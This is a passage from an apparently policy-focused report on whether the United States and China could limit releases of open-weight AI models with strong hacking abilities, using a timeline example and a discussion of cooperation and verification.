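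| China | High so far | High, since openness wins users | High at home, unclear for users abroad | High |
| Britain | Left mainly to developers | Low in its security policy | High, through testing and advice | Low |

### Whether one country can act alone

Opponents often argue that restrictions are useless if another country's developers publish anyway. An article in Just Security, for example, argues that ending American open releases would send the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China down. For the same reason, Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open models.

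Whether the argument is right depends on whose open models are ahead. Suppose Chinese developers are ready to publish a model with a new hacking ability in January, American developers would match it in May, and nobody else could until the following January.

| Who holds back | When attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | January |
| Only the United States | January |
| Only China | May |
| Both | The following January |

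In this example, American restraint alone gains no time, but it adds eight months once China also holds back. The example resembles 2026, when the open models most capable at hacking were Chinese. The argument against restricting American models is therefore strong for those weaker than GLM-5.3, but it would be weak if an American company were about to release a model much better than any Chinese one. It also doesn't apply to chip controls, which can slow a foreign developer without its government's agreement.

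A country acting alone could adopt a modest rule that blocks a release only if the model is substantially better at hacking than every open model already available. The rule would do little to hurt the country's ability to compete with its rivals. But it would not stop a series of releases that each improve slightly on the last, and each developer could wait for a foreign rival to release a more capable model and then match it.

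The House committees' main alternative, a competitive American open-weight model, has a similar limit. It could reduce dependence on China, and it would add little danger as long as it was worse at hacking than the best Chinese model. But if each country tried to overtake the other, attackers would get every improvement from both. The administration had not given the idea much formal priority by August, when its list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

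Strict limits on the strongest open models would need at least the United States and China to take part. Amodei acknowledges that his tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from them. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An article in Lawfare rejects the assumption that America cannot regulate AI because China won't. China's detailed rules for AI services at home support the article's position, but they show only that the Chinese government is willing to control what its own citizens use.

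China and the United States share less of an interest in preventing hacking than in preventing biological threats. A virus could spread to the country that released it, whereas a government may benefit when hackers attack its rivals, and both governments employ hackers themselves. But Chinese and American companies use much of the same software, so a worm like NotPetya could hurt both.

Breaches of an agreement on releases would be easier to detect than breaches of an agreement on training, because a country can train a model in secret but cannot release it publicly without other governments soon noticing. Those governments might not know who was responsible if the weights appeared anonymously, and by then they could not recall the copies. Governments would therefore have to agree on tests before publication, and China and the United States would each have to let someone they trust see the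 results.
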